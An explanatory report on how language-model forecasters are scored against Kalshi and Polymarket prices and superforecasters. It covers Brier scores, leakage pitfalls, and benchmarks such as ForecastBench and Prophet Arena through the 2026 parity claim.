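# How accurately language models forecast events, compared with prediction market prices

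## How forecasts are scored against a market price, and the first results in 2024

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast an event by giving a probability, such as a 30% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates in March. Since 2024, researchers have collected thousands of these forecasts and checked them against what happened. They compare the models' accuracy with that of skilled human forecasters, especially superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They also compare the models with prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Studies frequently refer to two of these markets, Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. A model can match one of the two benchmarks and still fall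 short of the other, so the comparisons need to be kept separate.

### What a contract price means

Someone who buys a Yes contract for 37 cents receives a dollar if the event happens and loses the 37 cents if it does not. The contract has a bid, the highest price a buyer is offering, and an ask, the lowest price a seller will accept. In Polymarket's example, the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40 cents, so the site displays the midpoint, 37 cents, as a 37% chance. If the bid and ask are more than 10 cents apart, it displays the price of the last trade instead. A trader who wants to trade immediately pays 40 cents to buy and gets 34 cents for selling. This gap barely affects a forecast's score, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to profit from the forecast.

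Each Yes contract has a matching No contract, and the two together always pay $1. If one trader bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, Polymarket uses their combined $1 to create one contract of each kind. The Yes prices also determine the No prices. In Kalshi's example, Yes has a bid of 71 cents and an ask of 74, so No has a bid of 26 and an ask of 29.

A price can be treated as a probability because trading moves it towards what traders with money at stake believe. Suppose the ask is 40 cents and a trader thinks the event has an even chance. The contract is worth 50 cents to her on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% sells, which pushes it down. This argument about incentives has weaknesses. For example, the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that a price need not equal the average belief. Testing whether prices work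 as probabilities in practice means comparing them with outcomes, which requires a score.

### The Brier score, calibration and the score gap

The usual score is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

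The error is squared so that forecasters can expect the best score by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is a penalty for stating anything other than the true chance, and it is zero only when p equals q.

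Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave where one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which of them are more likely to be chosen. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is more useful. The Brier score reflects this, at about 0.0085 for her and 0.0099 for the uniform forecast, where lower is better.

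The score gap is the market price's Brier score minus the forecaster's on the same questions, so a positive gap means the forecaster beat the price. Here is a made-up example with three questions.

| Question | Outcome | Market price | Forecaster | Price's squared error | Forecaster's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (1) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| B | No (0) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
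| C | No (0) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Average | | | | 0.163 | 0.180 |

The score gap is 0.163 − 0.180, or about −0.017. The forecaster was closer than the price on two questions out of three but still scored worse overall, because ten points of overconfidence hurt the score most when the forecast is already on the wrong side.

A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own because some question sets are less predictable than others. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, the usual frequency of such events, will average 0.25 on coin-toss questions and 0.0475 on questions about events with a 5% chance, a score five times better for the same modest knowledge. Paleka and colleagues also point out that the average rewards some skills more than others. On an even mix of those two kinds of question, a forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses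 scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses scores about 0.10, and so appears better. Scores are informative mainly when compared on the same questions. The forecast and the price should also date from the same moment, since prices tend to move closer to the truth as the answer approaches.

### How good a yardstick the price is

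Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential race over the campaign's final month in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.166 and Kalshi's 0.185. The three leading poll-based models, Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and The Economist, scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

The presidential result is less decisive than it looks because it covers one event, scored on thirty days. Polymarket's price for a Trump win averaged 59.5%, while the models hovered around 50%. Had Harris won, the same prices would have scored roughly 0.35, worse than the models, which would still have been near 0.25. The other races are more informative, and their scores are closer. Across nineteen Senate contests, the two exchanges scored 0.090 each, against 0.094 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.108 for The Economist. In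 twenty-four House districts, FiveThirtyEight clearly beat Kalshi, 0.192 to 0.241. Those House contracts had been open for only six days and had drawn $236,000 in total, against $10.1 million for the Senate contracts. These results suggest that market prices are harder to beat where more money is traded. Kalshi supplied the trading data for the study.

Market prices also err in consistent ways. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration over 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices on political questions are too close to 50%. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the question resolves corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Sports prices are nearly right in the last two days before resolution, while short-range weather prices are too far from 50%.

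Very cheap contracts have long had a reputation for being overpriced, but the evidence depends on how contracts are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when related contracts were grouped by event and each event counted equally. Such biases mean that a forecaster could get a positive score gap just by adjusting market prices in a known direction, with no insight into the events themselves.

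### Why the questions have to be open

Researchers often find it convenient to test a forecaster on questions that have already been resolved, because they can score the answers right away. A language model's training data stops at some date, so the model should not know about events after it. Paleka and colleagues describe how this kind of test goes wrong.

The training cut-off dates that developers publish are approximate. One version of GPT-4o gave its cut-off as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about later events. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it correctly described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, although this could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares instructing a model to disregard what it has learned with asking it questions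 whose answers cannot be in its training data, and concludes that the first is no substitute for the second.

Web search makes it more likely that a model will see the answer to a past question. Most forecasting systems look up news, so a researcher testing one on past questions has to restrict the search to pages from before the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Google's date filter does this, using 393 resolved questions and about a hundred pages for each. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One such page was a missile-tracking database from 2017 that its owners updated through 2023, and another was an old article with a sidebar of newer headlines.

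They then had a model forecast 93 questions for which such a page existed. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, no better than without search, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked the most. Because they had picked those questions for their leaks, the drop shows the size of the effect where leaks occur, and a typical test would be affected less. Even so, an error of that size is larger than nearly every difference between forecasters in this field.

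The answer to a question can also leak through logic alone. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could not yet have resolved to Yes. If the model has information that the test uses only settled questions, it can deduce that the answer is No without forecasting.

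The clean solution is to ask about events that have not happened and wait for the outcomes, which is slow. A model with search access can still look up the market price and repeat it. Its Brier score will then look excellent, but its score gap will be about zero, which is a good reason to report the gap.

### Halawi and colleagues' system

The first system to come near a human crowd's accuracy was published before most of these warnings. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began by asking 14 models for probabilities alone. Most did about as well as always answering 50%, or worse. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. The researchers then built a scaffolded system, a program that runs language models through a series of steps.

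To retrieve news articles, a model first splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for news services. A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarises the relevant ones. GPT-4 then reads the 15 most relevant summaries, restates the question, writes arguments for and against the event, weighs them, and checks its estimate for over- or underconfidence and against historical base rates. It does this with three different prompts. A second copy of GPT-4, which the researchers had trained further on examples of reasoning that had produced more accurate forecasts than the crowd's, adds three more forecasts. The system combines all six using a trimmed mean, an average that gives less weight to extreme values.

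"Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models" tested a language model system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. All the questions opened after 1 June 2023, later than the stated training cut-offs of the system's models. The system forecast each question on up to five dates while it was open, using news available by each date. Its average Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better).

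"Crowd" means different things on different platforms. On Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts without trading, it is a weighted median of those forecasts. On Polymarket it is the market price. The 300 Polymarket questions give a direct comparison with a price, and the system trailed the crowd by more there than it did overall, scoring 0.172 against the market's 0.127, a score gap of −0.045. Comparing raw scores across platforms can be misleading. The system's 0.134 on Metaculus questions was far better than the crowd's 0.200 on another platform, Manifold, but worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.104.

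The system did best relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure. On questions to which the crowd gave between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238 against the crowd's 0.240, a difference well within the statistical noise. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so neither set of forecasts was very informative on these questions. The system had a small lead, 0.240 against 0.247, on the 22% of forecasts that met three conditions: an unsure crowd, an early date, and at least five relevant articles. Selecting those forecasts, however, requires seeing the crowd's forecast first. On other questions, the system rarely gave very low probabilities even when the evidence supported them, which Halawi and colleagues suspected was a side effect of safety training.

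Averaging the system's forecast with the crowd's, with the crowd given four times the weight, improved the score from 0.149 for the crowd alone to 0.146. The improvement is only about one standard error, so the evidence is weak, but it hints that the system's mistakes were partly different from the crowd's. If so, a system that forecasts less accurately than the market price may still improve the forecast when combined with it.

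The leaks described above also apply to this test. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had settled early, and that knowing this was enough to infer the answer. They had no proof that this changed the result. If it did, it probably improved the system's score, which was still worse than the market's.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Every two weeks, the benchmark in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) issues 1,000 questions that nobody can answer yet, drawn from a bank that it refreshes nightly. Market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Dataset questions are made by filling in a template from a data series, for instance whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Half of the 1,000 questions pair two ordinary questions and ask for the probability of each combination of outcomes.

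To compare the models with people, the researchers drew 200 of the ordinary questions. They recruited 500 members of the public, who each answered 20 questions in an hour, and 39 superforecasters, who had nine days and could discuss the questions with one another for roughly the second half. Each group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The researchers tested 17 models with various prompts, and of these Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best.

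| Brier score | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters' lead over the best model, 0.026, was far too large to be chance. The model's tie with the public needs a closer look. For market questions, the researchers had put the platform's current crowd forecast into the prompts of all the top-scoring entries. Without that help the best score was 0.136, and the whole of the difference comes from the market questions. Part of the benefit was built into the scoring, too. Until a market question resolved, ForecastBench graded forecasts by their distance from the crowd's latest figure, so a model that stayed near the number in its prompt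 would do well for the time being. (ForecastBench has since changed its scoring, and its later rounds went very differently.)

On dataset questions, which had no crowd forecast to copy, Claude beat the public, scoring 0.138 to the public's 0.153 (lower is better). So the models were weakest on questions where people had already pooled their judgement, and those are the questions on which models can be compared with market prices. Retrieved news did not help the top models here, although it had clearly helped Halawi and colleagues' system.

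ForecastBench did not score the market price as a separate competitor. Prophet Arena, a 2025 benchmark, later did so with Kalshi's prices. At the end of 2024, the best direct evidence on how models compared with market prices still came from Halawi and colleagues' 300 Polymarket questions, on which a system built for forecasting trailed the market price by 0.045 in Brier score. On ForecastBench, the best model trailed superforecasters by 0.026 when given the crowd's forecast.

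## Prophet Arena tests models against Kalshi prices, 2025

Prophet Arena, a benchmark from the University of Chicago, scores the Kalshi price as a forecast alongside the models' forecasts of the same events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reports results for 23 entries, some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings. The models see the price before they forecast, which matters a good deal when interpreting their scores.

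### From a Kalshi event to a score

Every day at midnight UTC, Prophet Arena takes 20 unresolved events from Kalshi. It favours heavily traded events, a variety of subjects and recurring formats. An event is a question, such as who will win the 2025–26 NBA championship, with one or more Yes/No contracts, in this case one for each team.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with web access, then looks for ten recent sources on the event and summarises each in three sentences. The system adds Kalshi's last trade price and the current asking prices for Yes and No. Every model being tested receives the same summaries and prices and does no searching of its own, so a difference in their scores should reflect how they use the information.

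Each model gives a probability for every contract, with a short explanation. The instructions describe prices as a guide to what traders think and warn against relying on them alone. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, for example, the packet showed prices of about 74 cents for Madrid, 15 for a draw and 14 for Al Hilal, along with news that Madrid's Kylian Mbappé had a fever and that Al Hilal's top scorer was injured. GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance and a draw 20%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 79% and 13%. Both models' probabilities were within six points of the market price for every outcome.

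The models forecast the same event several times. Each new forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the event's close, so if the first is eight days ahead, the next ones are four days, two days, one day and twelve hours ahead. After the event resolves, the system averages the squared errors over the event's contracts and then averages over events, so a championship with thirty contracts counts no more than a match with three.

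Yang and colleagues leave out forecasts from the last three hours, arguing that these mostly test access to breaking news, which the shared packet holds fixed. This is sensible for comparing models with one another, but in the comparison with the market it removes the period when the price is most accurate. Some sports contracts, for example, keep trading during the game, when traders can watch the score.

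### Results up to October 2025

The main results cover 1,367 events that resolved by 11 October 2025. The calibration error in the table measures how far the average forecast was from the share of events that happened, within each of ten bands of stated probability. The return is the average payout from a simulated $1 bet, so 1.00 is break-even. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Score gap | Calibration error | Return on $1 |
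|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 ± 0.006 | +0.003 | 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | −0.002 | 0.043 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | −0.007 | 0.041 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | −0.010 | 0.067 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | −0.032 | 0.060 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |

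GPT-5's lead over the market price is half the margin of error on either score. A better test would calculate the margin of error on the difference between the scores, because GPT-5 and the market forecast the same events and probably did badly on many of the same ones. Without that test, the table supports calling GPT-5 and the market tied.

Of the 23 entries, GPT-5 at a lower reasoning setting also scored 0.187, and the other 21 scored worse than the market price. Several of those were very close to it, including OpenAI's o3 at 0.188. The weakest, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.303, worse than answering 50% every time.

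Sports events make up 76% of the set in the later version of the paper, although the share differs between versions. To see whether this mattered, Yang and colleagues rescored an earlier set, with forecasts up to 10 September, after reducing sports to a quarter of the events. GPT-5 scored 0.179 and the market 0.188 on all 816 events, compared with 0.128 and 0.149 on the 152 that remained, so GPT-5's lead grew from 0.009 to 0.021. The model may have done better against the price outside sports, but the smaller set has few events and the two intervals overlap. The overall lead also shrank from 0.009 in September to 0.003 in October, which suggests that the market did better than GPT-5 on the events added in between.

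All five featured models had a lower calibration error than the market price, though Gemini's was only barely lower. Part of the market's error may arise because the benchmark uses the last trade price, which can be hours old in a thinly traded contract, and traders may have changed their minds since.

Press coverage of the Prophet Arena leaderboard has quoted a "Brier score of 82.21%". A standard Brier score of 0.82 would be very poor, so the figure appears to be one minus the standard score. That score would be about 0.178, close to the 0.179 that GPT-5 had in September. Yang and colleagues do the same conversion in an appendix, where an expected squared error of 0.2625 becomes a "Brier Score" of 0.7375.

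### The $1 bet

For the return column, the system simulates spending $1 on every contract. It buys Yes if the model's probability is above the price and No if it is below. Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of p and the price of Yes is q. By the model's estimate, a dollar spent on Yes pays back p/q on average and a dollar spent on No pays back (1 − p)/(1 − q), so the rule picks the side with the higher expected return.

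In an example from the University of Chicago, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning a football match when the market price was 11 cents. By the model's estimate, a dollar spent on Yes would return an average of $2.73 (0.30/0.11), and a dollar spent on No would return 79 cents (0.70/0.89). The simulated trader therefore spent $1 on Yes, which bought about nine contracts. Toronto won, and the contracts paid out about $9.09, a profit of $8.09. If Toronto had not won, the trader would have lost the whole dollar.

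This single win is weak evidence that the model found an edge, although the university presents it that way. If the 11% probability had been exactly right, Toronto would still have won about one time in nine. Across all its bets, o3-mini got back 89.7 cents per dollar.

None of the 23 entries broke even. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best return, 0.982, with an interval of ±0.093 that extends well above 1. The upper end of GPT-5's interval is 0.985, so its loss is harder to put down to bad luck. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes "promising market returns". The returns look promising compared with the market's own 0.899, but a forecaster that agrees exactly with the price has no reason to buy either side, so its bets depend entirely on how the rule breaks ties. The main text breaks them towards Yes and an appendix towards No. A more useful benchmark is 1.00, because a trader could always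 keep the dollar.

An individual forecast can also be more accurate than another but earn less. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a true chance of 60% and the price is 50 cents. One model forecasts 45%, for an expected squared error of 0.2625, and another forecasts 90%, for an error of 0.33. The first model is more accurate, but it buys No and gets back 80 cents per dollar on average, while the second buys Yes and gets back $1.20, because the betting rule depends only on whether a forecast is above or below the price. In the full results, GPT-4o similarly ranked sixteenth on Brier score, counting the market as an entry, but second on returns.

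The rule also bets a full dollar however small the gap between the model's forecast and the price, whereas a careful trader would bet less or stay out. If a contract costs 97 cents and the model's forecast is 90%, the simulated trader spends its dollar on No at 3 cents and gets 33 contracts, which will usually be worthless. Such long-shot bets help explain why the returns have such wide intervals. They may also contribute to the losses, if cheap contracts are overpriced on Kalshi as some studies have found they are on Polymarket.

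### How the models used the price

Yang and colleagues tested which information the models relied on, using 100 events drawn at random from the benchmark. They gave the models both news and prices, only prices, only news, or neither. On average, the models did best with both and worst with neither. They did almost as well with prices alone as with both. Adding news to prices mainly made forecast quality less variable, and it seemed to help more on politics than on sports or entertainment.

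News summaries could also make forecasts worse. The researchers looked at two almost identical questions about the price of Bitcoin, five days apart in July 2025. The summaries improved the forecasts for one date and worsened them for the other. The summaries drew heavily on price-prediction websites, one of which gave a range from $82,822 to $121,797.

Without news or prices, a model can use only what it learned in training, which can be unreliable. In a separate test on 100 Kalshi events from before October 2023, GPT-5 was right about every economics and politics event it reported recalling. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout reported recognising events in every category, but nearly all of what they recalled about weather and politics was wrong.

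The way the researchers asked for a probability also affected GPT-5's score. It scored between 0.158 and 0.165 on the 100 events when they requested a number in six different ways, but its score worsened to 0.239 when they asked ten times for a plain Yes or No and used the share of Yes answers as the probability.

Across the full benchmark, several leading models were more accurate than the market price when the event was far off. As the event approached, the price improved faster and became more accurate than the models' forecasts. Traders can react to breaking news within minutes, while the models had only the packet they were given.

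But the packet included the latest price, so a model could have matched the market's accuracy by copying it. The models probably fell behind partly because their forecasts were not as close to certainty as the prices. Yang and colleagues found that on contracts that resolved to Yes, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market, especially when the price was close to $1. Llama 4 Scout's forecasts were the furthest below the price, while those of GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed it more closely. If the price is 98 cents, the model's forecast is 90% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.0004 for the price and 0.01 for the model.

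This comparison may overstate how much caution hurt the models' forecasts, because it leaves out contracts that resolved to No, for which a lower probability would have been more accurate. If market prices were too extreme, caution alone could also explain some of the models' advantage in calibration.

Because the models are given the market price, their forecasts are not independent of it. A program that repeated the price would have scored 0.187 and finished ahead of 21 of the 23 entries. A model that scored close to the market may have estimated the probabilities itself, or it may have stayed close to the price in its prompt. Prophet Arena tests whether a model can improve on the price when given that price and ten news summaries. In 2025 most entries were slightly less accurate than the price, and the evidence that GPT-5 improved on it is weak. The news-only condition is closer to an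 independent test, and the models did worse in it than when they had both news and prices.

### Scores without a matching price

KalshiBench, from December 2025, doesn't show models the market price or use it in scoring. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated training cut-offs. The models received each question and its rules, but no news. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a Brier score of 0.227. Since 40% of the questions resolved to Yes, always forecasting 40% would have scored 0.24.

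Nel describes Claude's score as approaching expert human performance because superforecasters typically score between 0.15 and 0.20. That range comes from a 2015 book about forecasting tournaments, so the superforecasters were answering different questions a decade earlier, and those questions may have been easier or harder. KalshiBench does not give the gap between the models' scores and the market's, although each of its 300 questions had a Kalshi price that could have been scored for a direct comparison.

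The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, much worse than the 40% baseline. Much of this probably comes from a misunderstanding of the prompt, which asked for a Yes or No answer and then a number for the model's confidence that the answer was Yes. A model that answers No should therefore give a number below 50. Nel's results include both counts.

| Model | Times it answered No | Times it gave Yes less than 50% | Brier score |
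|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 |

GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but gave Yes a probability below 50% only once. It was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer, so a No with 90% confidence was scored as a 90% chance of Yes. Claude, the only model whose two counts nearly match, is also the only one that beat the baseline. Nel concludes that longer reasoning makes calibration worse, but the main evidence is GPT-5.2's score, which is a poor measure of its forecasts.

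Lu (2025) borrowed a human benchmark in a similar way for *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, a July 2025 study that tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions, with news summaries supplied for each question. Lu took five forecasts per question from each model and scored their median. The best model, o3, scored 0.135. Lu collected the news after the fact with a date filter, which can leak answers, but o3 scored almost the same, 0.138, on 130 further questions for which the news dated from the day each question opened.

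Lu concludes that models have passed the level of a human crowd, using a crowd score of 0.149 from Halawi and colleagues' earlier questions, only some of which came from Metaculus. The Metaculus crowd in that study scored 0.104, and against that score o3 would appear to be well behind. Neither comparison is sound, because the questions differ. Lu acknowledges that scores from different question sets are not directly comparable but still relies on them for the conclusion.

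Lu also reports that experts scored far better than o3, at 0.023 against 0.135, but the experts' figure is the median of their scores across questions, which leaves out the effect of their few large misses, while o3's is a mean. The experts' mean was 0.157, worse than o3's. On the further questions, the experts' average of 0.122 was better than o3's. But the experts answered only 157 of the 334 main questions and 41 of the 130 further ones, and Lu does not report o3's scores on those questions alone.

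## From a clear human lead to near parity, October 2025 to December 2026

ForecastBench collected its own superforecaster forecasts, but only once, in July 2024, and newer models have answered different questions. Any comparison between the superforecasters and these models therefore depends on how the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, adjusts for question difficulty. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

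Superforecasters still led in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for them and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

### Projecting a date for parity

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, improved on that by 0.030, or about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the remaining gap of 0.020 would close in another 15 months, around the middle of 2026.

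Bastani and colleagues projected November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Their date is later because they fitted a line to several record-setting models, and GPT-4.5 did better than that line. Extending the line back from November 2026 at 0.016 a year puts it at about 0.109 when GPT-4.5 came out.

Extending a straight line assumes that the models improve by the same amount each year, however good they already are. That cannot continue forever, because the line would reach zero, a perfect score, around the end of 2031. The projection also assumes that superforecasters stay as accurate as they were in 2024, although they could improve too, perhaps by using AI. The interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the line to a few models, not the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down.

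On market questions, GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the price in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and half were within half a percentage point of them. Some of the measured progress therefore came from models getting better at copying the price. Among models that did not receive the price, scores on market questions improved faster, by 0.036 a year, though from a much worse starting point.

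By March 2026 the projected date had slipped to March 2027. The institute announced probable parity in July 2026, eight months before that date. July was within both intervals, but the line was a poor guide to the timing. One likely reason is that the October 2025 models were given basic prompts and no access to news, while the systems that caught up in 2026 could use any tools their developers chose.

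### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error. For dataset questions, the estimate comes from models that answered both older and newer questions. In a made-up example, superforecasters score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and model A scores 0.14. A year later, on new questions, model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0.17. Model A did 0.06 worse, so the new questions were apparently harder by that amount. Subtracting 0.06 from model B's score gives the equivalent of 0.11 on the old questions, just behind the superforecasters.

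ForecastBench uses a statistical model to estimate the accuracy of every forecaster and the difficulty of every question together. The method assumes that a language model's forecasting ability stays the same over time. If the model's knowledge has gone out of date, new questions will look harder than they are, and newer models will look better than they are. To limit this, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cut-off.

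For market questions in the tournament, ForecastBench estimates difficulty as the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructed the calculation from ForecastBench's code and data. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.083 and the market's is 0.100, a gap of 0.017. ForecastBench subtracts this gap from the market's average error across all its market questions, which was 0.077 in August 2026, to give the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.060.

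Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted adjusted scores to the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √score). Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The superforecasters' score of 0.060 becomes 75.6, which does not mean that they were right 75.6% of the time. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that does not. That forecaster is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of only 51.

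The index can also change even if the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because newly resolved questions raised the market's average error. Dominus found that their adjusted score relative to the market had not changed. Two index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day's leaderboard.

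### The July 2026 announcement

The institute opened its tournament to outside teams in October 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in early 2026, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that outside entries had taken second and third place. In March the superforecasters led overall by 70.6 to 67.9, and Cassi AI, a forecasting company, tied for second with Elon Musk's xAI. The best models had gained 2.4 points in the year to October 2025, so Kučinskas and colleagues estimated that the models were a little over a year of progress behind the superforecasters.

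About four months later, on 16 July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named Cassi's system as the best of several entries that were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

Cassi's scaffolded system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current information, and filters out whatever is irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability. Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system was similar in outline but combined the forecasts with a fixed average. The institute describes Cassi's changes since January as incremental, mainly better handling of information and more use of relevant data sources.

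The institute compared Cassi with the superforecasters using a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how much the results vary. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a superforecaster lead at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four values are above 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance, so none of these systems was significantly worse than the superforecasters.

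A p-value of 0.14 is, if anything, slight evidence that the superforecasters were still ahead. It does not show equal accuracy, because even a much weaker forecaster would pass the same test if there were few enough questions. To show that two forecasters are practically equal, researchers would need to decide how large a difference matters and then rule out anything larger.

ForecastBench has too little data to show that Cassi forecasts better than the superforecasters. The superforecasters' overall score gives their 57 resolved market questions the same total weight as their 521 dataset questions. Dominus calculates that their average score on the market questions is uncertain by about 0.017 in either direction, more than three times Cassi's lead of 0.005 on such questions. Cassi's entry was also the best of hundreds, so luck probably contributed to its score.

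That lead on market questions was still a first for an AI system. Cassi passed the superforecasters' median on 29 June and was ahead by 76.6 to 75.6 by August. An anonymous entry had also passed the median by July. The institute considers this result especially important because market questions often concern one-off events that call for judgement, whereas language models are well suited to looking up data and working out base rates.

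AI systems had caught up on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and ranks entries after about ten days. The institute considers these early rankings fairly stable, but they can change. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but only one still did in mid-April.

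The institute cautioned that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It concluded that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment criticised ForecastBench in April 2026 and again eight days after the July announcement. The company sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how models compare with human forecasters.

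The main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute accepts that this weakens the comparison and intends the new round to fix it. The age of the human forecasts would favour the AI systems if superforecasters have become more accurate since 2024, or if the difficulty adjustment has drifted. Age alone does not favour the AI systems, because ForecastBench scores the superforecasters on the questions they answered.

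Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 round did not show superforecasters at their best, because they worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The original study did let them discuss the questions for part of the time. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts the average at about eight forecasters per question and says that Good Judgment's basic service uses at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. The July announcement does not discuss this. Good Judgment warns that a new round with the same design would only make the comparison more recent, without fixing these problems.

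Good Judgment's third complaint is that dataset questions favor machines because they have long records and clear base rates, and that developers can prepare for them now that their sources are public. The institute agrees that models may have an advantage on these questions, and it planned to update them in the fall. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are similar, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. These are not the geopolitical problems that its clients pay for. The Messi question still requires a forecast, though, because a sports database can settle it only after the tournament.

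A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post pointed out that it compares a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. This favours the humans, because a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. A model that matches the median is therefore probably more accurate than the typical superforecaster. This matters less for Cassi's system, which also combines forecasts from several models.

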